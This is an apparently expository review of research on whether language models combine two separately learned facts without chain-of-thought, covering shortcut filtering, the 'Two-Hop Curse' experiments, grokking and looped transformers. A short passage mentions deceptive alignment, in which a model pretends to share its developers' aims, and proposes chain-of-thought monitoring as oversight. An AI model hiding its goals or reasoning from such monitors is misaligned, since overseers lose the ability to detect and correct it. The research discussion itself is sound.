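A model can complete "The capital city of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is" with "Paris" without using France at all, because texts about the tower constantly mention Paris. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) use this sentence in *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs* to illustrate a stored link between subject and answer. The question is especially easy because the tower is in Paris, so a model that ignored the word "capital" and named the tower's city would still be right. The same mistake on the Dallas question would produce "Dallas". The complete sentence may also have appeared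 in the training text, so the model can recite it. Yang, Sun and colleagues call this an exact match and treat it separately.

A model can also answer correctly from the wording of the relation alone. Another example from Yang, Sun and colleagues asks for the primary language of the country where Machu Picchu is located. Spanish is the main language of about twenty countries, so a model that answered "Spanish" to every question of this form would often be right. The researchers present the question as a case of latent reasoning through Peru, but to tell whether a given model reasons that way, we need to see what it answers when "Machu Picchu" is missing from the prompt.

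Both shortcuts also affect questions about single facts. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) estimated how much a model's answer depends on how often that answer appears in the training text, either with the subject or with the wording of the question. To isolate the causal effect, the study compared the answer that appears most often with a subject to the next most common one, keeping the subject and wording the same. It found that these counts influenced the models' predictions. Tests of composition use single-fact questions to establish what a model knows, so a lucky guess on one can make it look as if the model has a fact that it lacks.

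A name in the question may contain the answer or the bridge entity. If someone asks for the capital of the state where the Oklahoma City Thunder play basketball, the model can copy the answer from the team's name. If someone asks for the capital of the state where Texas Christian University is located, the name contains the bridge entity, Texas, and the model only has to know the capital of Texas.

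Some descriptions are so familiar that they work as names. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* gives the example "On what day of the month was the 17th US president born?" Writers so often introduce Andrew Johnson as the 17th US president that a model can probably identify him from the phrase at once, much as it combines "New" and "York" into a city. This isn't strictly a shortcut, because the model still goes through the bridge entity, but it has only one real lookup left to do. Few people refer to West Virginia as the 35th state to join the union, so the model has to do more work to identify it when asked for the motto of "the US State that was number 35 to join the union".

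### How often questions allow a shortcut

Yang, Sun and colleagues sorted two-hop questions separately for each of eight open models. They rephrased the prompts and hid the subject or one of the relations, and counted a question as a factual shortcut if the model could still produce the answer. They counted a question as latent reasoning only if it showed no sign of a shortcut and had a single answer that did not depend on context. The model also had to go through the expected bridge entity when it reasoned in writing.

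For LLaMA 2 7B, these criteria classed 1,878 of the 4,728 questions as shortcut questions and 328 as latent-reasoning questions. The rest met neither set of criteria. Across the eight models, there were between 3.7 and 6.7 shortcut questions for every latent-reasoning question. That ratio depends on the questions the researchers collected, many of them about landmarks and famous people, so it isn't an estimate for two-hop questions in general. The written-reasoning criterion is also weak evidence of how a model answers without writing out its reasoning, since a model could write "Peru" when asked to reason step by step but not use Peru when it answers immediately.

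But the sorting did match a difference inside the models. Yang, Sun and colleagues used the logit lens to read the LLaMA 2 models' vectors at the end of the subject. The bridge entity rose close to the top of the ranking in the middle layers on the latent-reasoning questions but not on the shortcut questions. The words they list for Machu Picchu begin with "Peru", while those for the Eiffel Tower include "Seine" and "Lyon" but not "France". Sorting questions by their answers alone can therefore provide some information about the mechanism, at least on average.

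*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) classified correct answers by the model's internal activity. It measured "knowledge neurons", units whose activity is tied to a particular fact, while the model answered each single-hop question, and used the results to set a threshold. If the neurons for a fact stayed well below the threshold during the two-hop question, the study concluded that the model had not properly recalled that fact. It counted a correct answer as composition only if the model had recalled both facts, and as a shortcut otherwise.

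This sorting is meant to identify how the model reached its answer, whereas hiding part of a question shows only how the model could have reached it. But the sorting assumes that a model recalls a fact through the same neurons in a long question as in a short one. If the model can use different neurons, the method will misclassify some cases of composition as shortcuts.

### Removing the shortcuts

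The most thorough attempt to rule out shortcuts in tests that use real-world facts is SOCRATES, the dataset from Yang, Kassner and colleagues' paper on shortcuts (preprint 2024; Findings of ACL 2025). It contains 7,232 pairs of single-hop and two-hop queries, covering 17 combinations of relations and four types of bridge entity: cities, countries, universities and years. The researchers tested 41 open and closed models from nine families.

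The first step in avoiding shortcuts is to choose relations whose starting entity and final answer rarely appear together in text. Asking for the capital of the country where a person was born is a poor choice, because a biography may well mention both the person and the capital. Asking which country hosted an event in the person's birth year is better, because few people writing about an actress have a reason to mention where the Olympics took place when she was born. This question can still allow a shortcut if the host country often appears beside her name, as "United States" does beside Scarlett Johansson's.

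Yang, Kassner and colleagues searched very large public collections of training text and excluded any question whose subject and answer might have appeared together. A single document containing both was enough to exclude a question, even if it did not describe how the two were connected. They also removed questions that a model might guess, and questions in which a partial match between names could reveal the answer.

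The remaining questions still can't measure composition for a model that lacks the facts. Each two-hop query therefore comes with its two single-hop queries, and the score includes only questions for which the model gets both of these right:

latent composability = (both single answers right, combined answer right without CoT) / (both single answers right).

On the same questions, latent composability equals one minus the compositionality gap. In the earlier example, the gap rose to 60% once the stored associations were gone, so latent composability was 40%. Real filters are less precise than the one in that example.

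### Countries, years and the effect of writing

Latent composability depends heavily on the type of bridge entity. The best models reached about 80% when it was a country but only about 5% when it was a year. The 5% is low enough that leftover guessing could account for some of it.

An overall score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of questions. A model that scored 80% on countries and 5% on years would get 42.5% on a test with equal numbers of each, but 12.5% on a test with nine times as many years as countries. Years predominate in SOCRATES, which helps explain why GPT-4o did so badly on it without CoT.

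The model scored 92.8% with CoT, so even if all its mistakes were on year questions, it answered at least 85% of those correctly. It could recall someone's year of birth and work out what happened in that year, but had trouble when it had to do both without writing out the steps.

Latent composability rose only slightly with model size. This fits the suspicion that the larger Llama 3 models do better on less strictly filtered tasks partly because of memorised pairs, but the tasks and models differ too much to be sure.

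Yang, Kassner and colleagues also tracked latent composition during pretraining and saw it emerge. A model can thus acquire some ability to combine facts just by learning to predict text, without later training on two-hop questions. This doesn't explain why the ability extends to countries but hardly at all to years.

### Why a year may be harder than a country

Part of the difference seems to arise in the first hop. Yang, Kassner and colleagues looked for the intermediate answer inside the models and found it more often on the kinds of question with higher latent composability. If a model seldom forms a usable representation of 1984 when it processes a mention of Scarlett Johansson's year of birth, the second hop has nothing to work from. But this doesn't explain why the representation would seldom form when the same models can state the year if asked directly.

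The explanation may lie in how the two kinds of entity appear in training data. When asked why real facts combine better than invented ones, Balesni and colleagues said they had no good explanation, but suggested that a bridge entity may have to occur in many facts, both at the end of a fact and as its subject. Countries often occur in both positions. People are born in them and companies have their headquarters in them, and each has a capital, a currency and a language. Years are common at the end of a fact ("born in 1984") but are less often the subject of one. Writers usually mention "the 1984 Summer Olympics", where the year is part of the event's name, so a model may have learned to recall facts from that name without learning to recall them from the year alone.

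*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) supports the general idea that knowing two facts doesn't guarantee the ability to combine them. Its questions include "What is the birthday of X's friend?", where the friend is one of 100,000 individuals. In most of the experiments, models very rarely combined the facts for people in a held-out group, even when they correctly named the friend and the friend's birthday. Having so many possible friends may make the bridge hard to pick out, but a large number of candidates can't be the whole reason years are difficult bridges, because the birth years of well-known people don't greatly outnumber the world's countries.

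Networks may also handle numbers differently from names. Gurnee and colleagues' experiments on Claude, in which swaps of number words failed, suggest this. Many models also split "1984" into two tokens and normally produce it in two passes, but a silent lookup needs the full year in one pass. Splitting alone probably doesn't prevent the lookup, because models also split many names that they can use as bridge entities, such as "John Lennon".

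The contrast may also be partly due to hints about countries that the filter doesn't remove. A Finnish surname suggests Finland even to a model that knows nothing else about the person, and many other facts about someone point to the same country. A name doesn't indicate a year of birth as precisely. A loose association with Finland might be enough to favour Helsinki, but knowing only that someone was born in the 1980s isn't enough to identify the host of a particular year's Olympics. If so, the 80% partly reflects how many clues lead to a country, and would overstate how well models carry out two exact lookups.

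These explanations are compatible, and SOCRATES was not designed to distinguish between them. Difficulty with numbers is not a fixed limit of language models, since Gemini 3 Pro did well on the later dataset, which relies heavily on numbers as intermediate answers.

### What the filter can miss

Most developers don't publish their training text, so researchers have to use other collections to estimate which names appeared together in a closed model's training data. If they find a subject and answer in the same public document, the model plausibly learned a link between them, since closed models probably learned from much of the same web. If they find no such document, they can be less sure that there is no link, because the developer may have used books, licensed archives or generated text that the public collections lack.

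*Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (2024) provides some evidence that one corpus can be used in place of another. For 3,000 chains of facts, the study counted how often the first subject and the final answer occurred together in Wikipedia and in a sample of Dolma. The rates were similar, and the study concluded that Wikipedia could serve as an approximation. However, some agreement is to be expected because Dolma includes Wikipedia. The result also supports estimates of how common shortcuts are across many questions more than conclusions about any single pair. A filter like the one for SOCRATES depends on rare cases, where a single unseen document could matter, and similar averages are weak evidence about those cases.

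Searching training documents for two names can miss cases where the model saw the facts together. A page may write "America" instead of "United States" or refer to Johansson by her surname, and the same facts may appear together in another language. Developers also commonly join short documents into one training sequence, so two names can appear together in training without sharing a document. The search can also produce false matches, because a long document may mention two names so far apart that the model never processed them together. Balesni and colleagues conclude that filtering text at this scale is too difficult to support strong claims about how much of a model's success on real facts comes from memory, so they turned to invented facts.

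A stricter filter reduces these risks but makes the remaining questions less typical. Famous people and places are mentioned alongside so many other things that questions about them are removed first. The same rule would have removed most of Compositional Celebrities. The remaining questions probably involve more obscure facts, which a model may recall less reliably, and more unusual combinations of relations. Both could lower the score for reasons unrelated to the ability to combine facts.

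The filter also discards questions that have a shortcut the model didn't need. A model could therefore score low after filtering and still often compose facts on ordinary questions. The low score would show that it composes poorly on facts like those in the remaining questions.

High scores are more informative. Suppose a model gives the right answers for hundreds of subjects that never appeared with those answers in its training data. It can't have memorised the pairs, and a general preference for common answers would not produce the right answer for so many different subjects. Something in the network must connect information learned from separate texts. If the search missed a few documents, they might explain a handful of correct answers, but hardly a success rate of 80%.

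A model that connects facts may not use the bridge entity the experimenter had in mind. It might get from Machu Picchu to Spanish through the nearby city of Cusco, without representing Peru. It would then have combined two facts, but not the expected ones. It might also go from a Finnish-sounding name to a loose cluster of Finnish things and pick the one that is a capital. Whether that cluster counts as a representation of Finland depends partly on how "representation" is defined, and correct answers alone can't settle it.

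### Texas as a bridge entity

SOCRATES has no category for US states, so it provides no direct figure for questions like the one about Dallas. Texas is more like a country than a year. It has a name, a capital, a governor and many towns, and it appears in text both as a location and as a subject. If these properties make countries easy for models to use, they should help with states too.

The comparison is evidence that a capable model can combine the facts through Texas, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular model did so. The 80% figure comes from the best models in the test, and Claude 3.5 Haiku belongs to the smallest and cheapest line of Claude models. People also write much more about some states than others, so a model that can use Texas as a bridge might fail with a state that appears less often in its training data.

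The filter would also remove the Dallas question among the first, because Dallas and Austin appear together so often. A success rate measured on pairs that never appear together in training doesn't show how much a model relies on each of two routes when both are available, as they are in Lindsey and colleagues' graph.

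## What happens when a model is taught two invented facts separately?

Using invented facts avoids the uncertainties of filtering real questions, because the experimenter writes every document that contains them. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, taught models pairs of invented facts, with the two facts in separate documents. The models recalled both facts but could not combine them without chain-of-thought reasoning (CoT). The researchers first took this as a sign of a general weakness in language models, but revised that view after models did combine an invented fact with a real one.

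### Russ, Hay and Showing

The invented facts concern characters in a fictional saga called "Spouses". Each triplet consists of a person, that person's spouse and the city where the spouse was born. In one triplet, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. The two-hop question is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", so Russ is the subject entity, Hay the bridge entity and Showing the answer entity. Balesni and colleagues chose names that are single tokens for Llama 3, which is presumably why many of them are ordinary English words. Because the city is a single token, the model has to produce the whole answer in one forward pass.

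They generated 693 triplets and split them into 450 "demonstrated" triplets and 243 held-out ones. For a demonstrated triplet, the training data include the two single questions and the two-hop question, which appears both with a written reasoning step and with an immediate answer. For a held-out triplet, the data include only the two single questions. The researchers wrote each question and answer in 30 different wordings, so that the model would learn the fact and not just one sentence. This makes

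450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 54,000 + 14,580 = 68,580

training examples.

The demonstrated triplets are meant to encourage the model to learn a general method. A model could answer the demonstrated questions by memorising 450 cities, but looking up the spouse and then the spouse's birthplace would also work for held-out triplets. The test therefore uses only two-hop questions about held-out triplets.

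Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o in this way. Each test prompt began with 20 solved examples from the training data. In the no-CoT condition, the researchers also restricted the two open models, Llama and Qwen, to answers from the test set, so any wrong answer was still one of the cities.

### Perfect recall without composition

All four models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the held-out two-hop questions with CoT. GPT-4o did worse with CoT than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers call odd and tentatively attribute to OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Without CoT, all four models performed at chance, which is about 0.4% if each of the 243 held-out triplets has its own city.

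Accuracy alone could hide partial success. A model that ranked Showing second among the 243 cities would score zero on that question, although it would clearly know something about the answer. For the two open models, Balesni and colleagues therefore also measured the loss,

loss = −ln p(correct answer),

which falls as the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. A model that spread its probability evenly over 243 cities would have a loss of ln 243, or about 5.5. If it could narrow the choice to ten cities that included the right one, the loss would be about 2.3, even if its first choice was usually wrong.

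The researchers compared this loss with the loss on the same answers shuffled among the questions. If a model had even slight information about where Russ's spouse was born, it should have given the correct city, Showing, a higher probability than a city from someone else's triplet. But the two losses stayed nearly identical throughout training. This is much stronger evidence of failure than a low score, because it means the models' probabilities contained almost no information about the right city.

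Some of the usual explanations for a compositionality gap do not apply here. The models were trained on each fact in 30 wordings and, through the demonstrated triplets, on thousands of examples of the combined question. The recall test reused questions from training, so perfect scores on it could reflect memorised sentences. However, the models also used the facts correctly in CoT answers to questions that were not in their training data, which would be hard to do with memorised sentences alone.

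The researchers also varied Llama's training data. CoT performance on the held-out questions was much worse when they removed the examples with written reasoning, and also when they trained only on single facts. No-CoT accuracy stayed at chance with every mixture, so the demonstrations helped the model reason in writing but did not teach it to combine facts silently.

### Two attempted repairs

Storing the facts in the wrong order might explain part of Llama's failure, but its chance-level score suggests that something else contributed too. If the order were random, about half the pairs would still be usable.

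Balesni and colleagues tested this by training different layers on different facts. They taught the spouse facts while updating only layers 0–12 of Llama's 32, then the birthplace facts while updating only layers 12–24. In a third stage, they trained every layer on the two-hop questions. They ran the whole sequence twice to limit how much the model forgot between stages.

Training in stages lowered accuracy on single facts and on CoT questions, though both stayed above zero. Restricting training to particular layers slightly reduced the no-CoT loss, but the loss stayed close to chance and accuracy did not improve. Putting the facts in the right order was therefore not enough, though the experiment can't rule out order as one of several obstacles.

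The other repair rewarded the model for working out the bridge entity internally. Ordinary training checks only the final answer, so a model gets the same reward whether it reaches Showing through Hay or memorises the link from Russ. The researchers added a second term to the training objective:

total loss = language-modelling loss + c × auxiliary loss.

The auxiliary loss depended on the model's vector after layer 10, at the last token of the description of the bridge entity. In "the singer of the song Imagine", this is the last token of "Imagine". One version of the loss applied the logit lens to this vector and rewarded the model if the lens predicted the bridge entity. The other rewarded similarity between this vector and the one the model uses for the bridge entity as an input token. The researchers set the weight c to 0.01 for the first version and 0.1 for the second, the best values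 in their search.

Neither version raised no-CoT accuracy. On the training questions, the auxiliary loss fell to zero, so the model had learned to produce the required bridge entities at layer 10. On held-out questions, the loss stayed close to chance. The model had apparently memorised which vector to produce for each training question without learning how to find the spouse of a new person.

The second repair was supposed to complete the first hop so that the model could attempt the second hop, but on held-out questions the first hop's answer never appeared at the chosen position. The result doesn't show, then, whether Llama could have found Showing if Hay had been present at layer 10. The researchers also point out that their objective didn't reward the model for using the bridge entity after producing it.

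### Facts in the same document or prompt

Llama did answer some held-out questions without CoT when both facts appeared together in the training documents, as in "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing." The rest of the training was the same. The marriage always came first because of the "reversal curse", an earlier finding that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that run from B to A.

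This success is weak evidence of composition. When a model learns to predict "Showing" in a document that has already mentioned Russ, it can form a direct link from Russ to Showing, just as it might link Dallas to Austin. Balesni and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation. Training on the new documents can therefore create shortcuts, even though the invented names rule out shortcuts from pretraining.

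To make the setting more like ordinary text, the researchers put other material between the two facts. Sentences about Russ's height and Hay's climbing made little difference. Facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, though it stayed above chance, and facts about ten other couples brought it down to chance. Even then, the loss was still lower on the correct answers than on shuffled ones, which was not the case when the facts were in separate documents.

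A score above chance doesn't show that the model combined the two facts, because it could learn that Russ goes with the cities in his document without learning which one is his spouse's birthplace. With three other couples, the document names four cities, so choosing among them at random would be right 25% of the time. When a reader raised this objection, the authors were sympathetic to the view that success with same-document facts probably isn't true reasoning, and wished they had compared their results with such a baseline.

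The reader also repeated the training with a different random seed. Accuracy with three other couples rose to about 25%, from an average of about 5% in the original runs. The reader took this as a sign of real composition, but choosing randomly among the four cities would give the same rate. A better test would count the wrong answers that come from the right document. If the model can combine the facts, it should name the correct city more often than each of the other three.

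In another test, the researchers put the facts in the prompt instead of fine-tuning Llama on them. The prompt contained the two facts about Russ and Hay, along with facts about ten other triplets in random order. Llama again answered some questions without CoT but, as in Detkov and colleagues' control experiment, both facts were in the prompt, so the model did not have to recall either.

Even this easier task can be hard for a model that has had only general pretraining. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50% on a simple two-hop question about birth years stated in the prompt, where guessing would give 33.3%.

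### One invented fact and one real one

The most important result comes from an experiment that Balesni and colleagues added when they revised the paper. They taught Llama 3 8B Instruct only the first fact and used a second fact that it had learned in pretraining. For example, they taught it that the favourite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, an invented person, is Scala. The model had already learned that Martin Odersky created Scala, so they could ask it who created Nadia's favourite language. They could also ask when that language was released.

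There were 17 such datasets, each with about 20 invented facts linking people to real entities, such as languages and countries. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each dataset, with three random seeds, and asked 63 types of two-hop question in total. The training data included no two-hop questions.

The models recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and correctly answered about 65% of the questions about real ones. On the two-hop questions, they averaged about 20% accuracy without CoT, and their loss on the correct answers was well below their loss on shuffled answers. Since the models didn't know every real fact, 20% understates how well they combined the facts they knew. If all their correct answers came from the 65% of questions for which they knew the real fact, they combined the two facts in about 31% of those cases (20/65). Results varied a great deal by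 entity type.

Balesni and colleagues say that no shortcut could produce this result. The model can't have memorised the pair, because no training document linked this Nadia to Odersky. A tendency to give common answers can't explain the loss either. If the model favoured "Martin Odersky" whenever a question asked for the creator of a language, it would give his name the same probability for Nadia as for someone who prefers Python, and shuffling the answers wouldn't change the loss.

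But a surname can be a clue here too. One of the researchers' example facts is that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen was born in Finland, which her Finnish surname already suggests. Shuffling doesn't remove this clue, because the surname still fits the correct answer better than the shuffled one. A better control is to ask the same questions before teaching the facts.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) provides this control. It uses a version of the benchmark with 18 datasets and 1,380 two-hop questions, and compares several ways of teaching the invented facts:

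| No-CoT accuracy | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hop, before learning the invented facts | 8% | 9% |
| Two-hop, after ordinary fine-tuning | 17% | 11% |
| Two-hop, fine-tuning with the logit-lens reward (c = 0.01) | 22% | 14% |
| Two-hop, after a new method called LEGIBLE | 49% | 41% |
| Real fact alone | 67% | 66% |

Llama answered 8% of the questions correctly before it had learned anything about the people in them, so guesses and clues of this sort could account for nearly half of its 17% accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning. The nine-percentage-point increase still supports the original conclusion, especially as the shuffled-answer test had already ruled out a general preference for certain answers. Qwen's accuracy rose by only two points, so ordinary fine-tuning gives little evidence that Qwen composes facts at all.

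The increase under LEGIBLE is too large for such doubts to matter much. Both models combined invented and real facts on many questions. Their scores hardly changed under a stricter rule that rejected any answer that named the bridge entity, with Llama scoring 47% and Qwen 40%.

These results show that some language models can combine a recently learned fact with an older one in a single pass, even though the two never appeared together, but not that the models do so reliably or normally answer familiar questions that way.

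### From "curse" to "lessons"

The first version of the paper came out in November 2024, before the experiment with real second facts. It defined the two-hop curse as a complete failure to combine separately learned facts without CoT. The name alluded to the reversal curse. Balesni and colleagues thought both curses might come from a fundamental limit on language models, which process information in only one direction through their layers.

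In the first version, the researchers also took the poor no-CoT results on real facts as support for the curse. They speculated that where models succeeded, the relevant facts had appeared together in pretraining or the models had memorised the answers.

They saw another possible benefit for AI safety besides easier oversight through the chain of thought. A model that can't combine facts without writing out its reasoning might have more trouble pursuing a hidden goal. This could reduce the danger of deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims.

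According to a later notice, further results contradicted the paper's key claims. The 2025 revision, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, describes the results with invented first facts as definitive evidence that language models can perform latent composition. The earlier and revised claims cannot both be true in general, because Llama combined two facts it had learned separately, one about Scala's creator in pretraining and one about Nadia in fine-tuning.

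Balesni and colleagues narrowed their conclusion from the experiments with two invented facts, although the experiments did not change and nobody found an error in the scores. In the first version, they used the failure to combine Russ's and Hay's facts to support a claim about language models in general. In the revision, they describe it as a failure under particular training conditions and warn that it may be an artefact of a setup far removed from how leading models learn.

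Readers pressed the authors on whether the revision went too far in the other direction. The authors replied that they had not meant to suggest latent composition simply works, and agreed that an average of about 20% is unreliable. They had expected something like the reversal curse, and conceded that they might have reacted too strongly when they did not find it. One reader argued that this messy result did not rule out other sharp differences between how people and language models learn.

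The revision also gives less weight to two-hop questions as a guide to safety. Balesni and colleagues now recommend testing oversight directly, by having a model attempt a harmful task while another model reads its chain of thought. They were reluctant to draw conclusions about agents from short factual questions, tested mostly on models far behind the leading ones, especially without a clear explanation for the results.

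### How much the failure depends on fine-tuning

A model that fails on invented facts may be unable to compose facts in general, or it may have learned these facts in a form that only supports direct recall. Balesni and colleagues considered the second possibility and had some evidence against it. The reversal curse appears whether models learn facts during pretraining or fine-tuning, which suggests that models store facts similarly in both cases. The researchers also hoped that the 30 wordings would make the invented facts more like ordinary knowledge.

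The results for Nadia suggest that fine-tuned facts are not simply unusable in composition, since an invented fact did combine with a real one. Preliminary experiments suggested that the contrast with Russ and Hay was not due to the learning rate, the number of passes through the data or the use of paraphrases. But the questions also differed in order. Those about Nadia took the form "Consider the favorite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen. What is its release year?", which finishes describing the bridge entity before asking for anything about it. The question about Russ asks for a city first, which may be harder.

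Llama's training also covered the bridge entities very unevenly. Scala appeared in many pretraining documents and in connection with many facts, while Hay appeared as a character only in facts about a marriage and a birthplace. This difference doesn't explain the failure by itself, but it makes the experiment a poor guide to questions about Texas, which appears in a great many facts.

The gains from LEGIBLE are the clearest evidence that the method of teaching matters. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, the models recalled the invented facts perfectly after every method of training, yet Llama's two-hop accuracy ranged from 16% to 49% depending on the method. So perfect recall doesn't show that a model has stored a fact in a form it can use for other tasks. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) draws a similar distinction between "active" facts,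 which support further inferences, and "inert" ones, which a model can only recall. However, the LEGIBLE result in the table is for combining an invented fact with a real one, so it doesn't show that the same method would let a model combine two invented facts, such as Russ's marriage and Hay's birthplace.

The failure isn't limited to fine-tuning either. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, trained transformers on a synthetic corpus and tested them on questions whose bridge entity had appeared in no two-hop training example. Hay was also absent from those examples if Russ's triplet was held out. A standard transformer answered almost none of the questions. This makes it less plausible that Balesni and colleagues got their null result only because they taught the facts late, though controlled experiments on artificial text can't show what happens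 when a large model learns from the web.

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, found signs that a transformer has to learn each fact twice before using it to answer latent two-hop questions. Llama learned the held-out facts about Russ and Hay only as answers to single questions, which might not have been enough for two-hop questions. But it also learned Nadia's favourite language only as a single fact, and it sometimes combined that fact with what it knew about Scala. If models must learn facts twice, that requirement can't apply in the same way to every fact.

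## Why do separately learned facts fail to combine?

Without CoT, the fine-tuned models in the "Spouses" experiment could not answer where Russ's spouse was born, although they had learned that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. Balesni and colleagues suspect that a model learns Hay in one form as an answer and in another as the subject of a question, and can't convert one into the other in a single pass. Other researchers have since tested this idea by training small transformers from scratch, which lets them control every fact in the training data, and by editing facts in larger models.

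### The bridge entity as output and as input

When a model learns "Russ is married to Hay", training rewards it for making "Hay" the most probable next token. The vector it builds to do this only has to produce the right word at the last layer. When the model learns "Hay was born in Showing", "Hay" is an input token, and the model learns to look up the birthplace from the representation its lower layers form of that token.

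The question about Russ's spouse doesn't contain the token "Hay", so the model has to start the second lookup from the vector it built to output "Hay". Training on the single facts did nothing to make this vector resemble the one the model builds when it reads "Hay".

This hypothesis explains why CoT helps, since writing "Hay" turns the output into an input. It doesn't explain why Llama could sometimes combine Nadia's favourite language with what it knew about Scala. Llama learned "Scala" as an output in fine-tuning, just as it learned "Hay", so it should have had the same difficulty.

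A competing explanation is that the second fact is stored in the wrong layers. If the layers after the first lookup don't contain Hay's birthplace, the model can't find it there, however it represents Hay. The attempt to put Llama's facts in the right layers did not help, but the form of the representation could still be a problem. Llama learned the birthplaces in the held-out triplets, including Hay's, only from text that named the person, so it was never trained to look them up from anything else.

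### What very long training can teach

The controlled experiments build on a design by Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They trained an eight-layer transformer on an artificial world of 2,000 entities, each the subject of 20 facts. The training data contained all 40,000 facts and many two-hop questions, but the researchers kept 5% of the facts out of these questions.

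After about 14,000 training steps, the model had fitted over 99% of its training data but answered at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions about the unreserved facts correctly. When training continued for about 50 times as long, accuracy rose to almost 100%, a delayed generalisation that researchers call "grokking". Accuracy on questions built from the reserved facts was still zero after 2 million steps.

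Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much each solution has to store. With 7.2 two-hop questions for each unreserved fact, a model that memorises everything needs

40,000 + 7.2 × 38,000 = 313,600

items. A model that composes needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 items. Training slowly favours the cheaper solution, partly through weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The saving grows with the number of two-hop questions per fact, and so does the speed of learning. With 18 questions per fact, the model reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting the training data.

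The model needs two copies of a fact because the two lookups happen at different depths. Logit lens and patching experiments showed that the layers up to layer 5 retrieved the bridge entity and later layers retrieved the second fact. Training does not encourage the model to store a fact in the upper layers unless some training question uses it as the second hop, and no training question used the reserved facts that way.

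The same kind of model did generalise to reserved facts when it had to compare two entities. A comparison also needs two facts, but neither lookup depends on the other's result. The difficulty therefore seems to be in passing a result from one lookup to the next.

Grokking may matter less than this history suggests. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) studies transformers that reuse their layers. It reports that, on questions like those in training, the models follow the same reasoning path before and after grokking. It also finds that a model can grok without composing facts.

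Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that their training data gave Llama much less incentive to compose facts, because it contained only one two-hop fact for every two single facts. But Wang and colleagues' account implies that more two-hop examples would not have helped with Russ, because the fact about Hay's birthplace would still have appeared only on its own.

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained GPT-2-style models on questions with two, three and four hops. The training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly. Curriculum training reduced the data requirement but did not eliminate it. The number of possible questions also grows exponentially. If every entity has 20 facts, each starting entity has 400 two-hop questions, 8,000 three-hop questions and 160,000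 four-hop questions.

### Which of the two facts causes the failure

Wang and colleagues tested reserved facts with questions in which both facts were reserved, so the test could not show which one the model had trouble with. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* also reserves each fact on its own. The researchers trained the same kind of eight-layer model and tested it on new questions, varying whether both facts, only the first, only the second or neither had already appeared in two-hop training questions. The model succeeded when the second fact had already served as a second hop, although it took longer if the first fact was reserved. When the second fact was reserved, accuracy stayed near chance.

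To see why a reserved first fact did little harm, the researchers patched the bridge entity's vector at layer 5. Suppose Hay is both Russ's spouse and the owner of a bakery. They would take the vector the model forms for the bakery's owner and insert it into the question about Russ's spouse. If the model still answers "Showing", it represents Hay similarly however the prompt describes Hay.

Early in training, such swaps usually made the model answer incorrectly. As the model got better at new two-hop questions, its answers began to stay correct after a swap. Vectors from reserved facts became interchangeable later than the others, at about the time the model began to answer questions with a reserved first fact correctly.

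A second test examined what the upper layers do. The researchers looked for a single matrix W that would turn the vector at a middle layer into the vector at the last layer:

h(last) ≈ W h(middle).

For single facts, the fit was nearly perfect from layer 5 onward, because the lower layers had already retrieved the answer and the upper layers only converted it into an output. For two-hop questions, the fit at layer 5 was much worse, because the upper layers still had to do a lookup. The researchers conclude that learning a fact in isolation trains the upper layers to pass on an answer but not to look it up.

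The poor fit alone is weak evidence for this, because any model that composes must do more than a linear conversion after it finds the bridge. A training experiment is better evidence. The researchers continued to train only the upper layers on the reserved single facts, but supplied the subject and relation as internal vectors instead of tokens. Accuracy improved substantially on the questions the model had failed, even though this extra training included no two-hop questions.

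These results are better explained by the upper layers lacking a copy of the fact than by their being unable to read the bridge entity. On average, only one of each entity's 20 facts was in the reserved 5%, so nearly every bridge entity had already served as a bridge to other facts. The upper layers had learned to look up those other facts from the entity, but not the reserved one.

### Using the same layers twice

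A looped transformer passes its vectors through the same layers more than once. Any fact available to the first lookup is also available to the second, so the model needs to store each fact only once. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, the researchers gave the bottom four and top four layers the same weights and retrained the model, using both artificial data and natural-language questions derived from Wikidata, a public database of facts.

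| Facts that had appeared in two-hop training | Standard model, artificial data | Looped model, artificial data | Looped model, Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Near 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second only | Improves late in training | 97% | 98% |
| First only | Near chance | 97% | 79% |
| Neither | Near chance | 84% | 66% |

Looping also changed how the model represented the bridge entity. The researchers compared the entity's vector at layer 5 with the vector at layer 1 when the entity's name was in the input. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was about 0 in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped one.

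Sharing layers doesn't always make these vectors match. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a looped model on two separate worlds of 500 entities each. The model learned the single facts of both worlds but was trained on two-hop questions about only the first, so no entity in the second had served as a bridge during training. It correctly answered 71.1% of new two-hop questions about the first world and 8.3% of those about the second.

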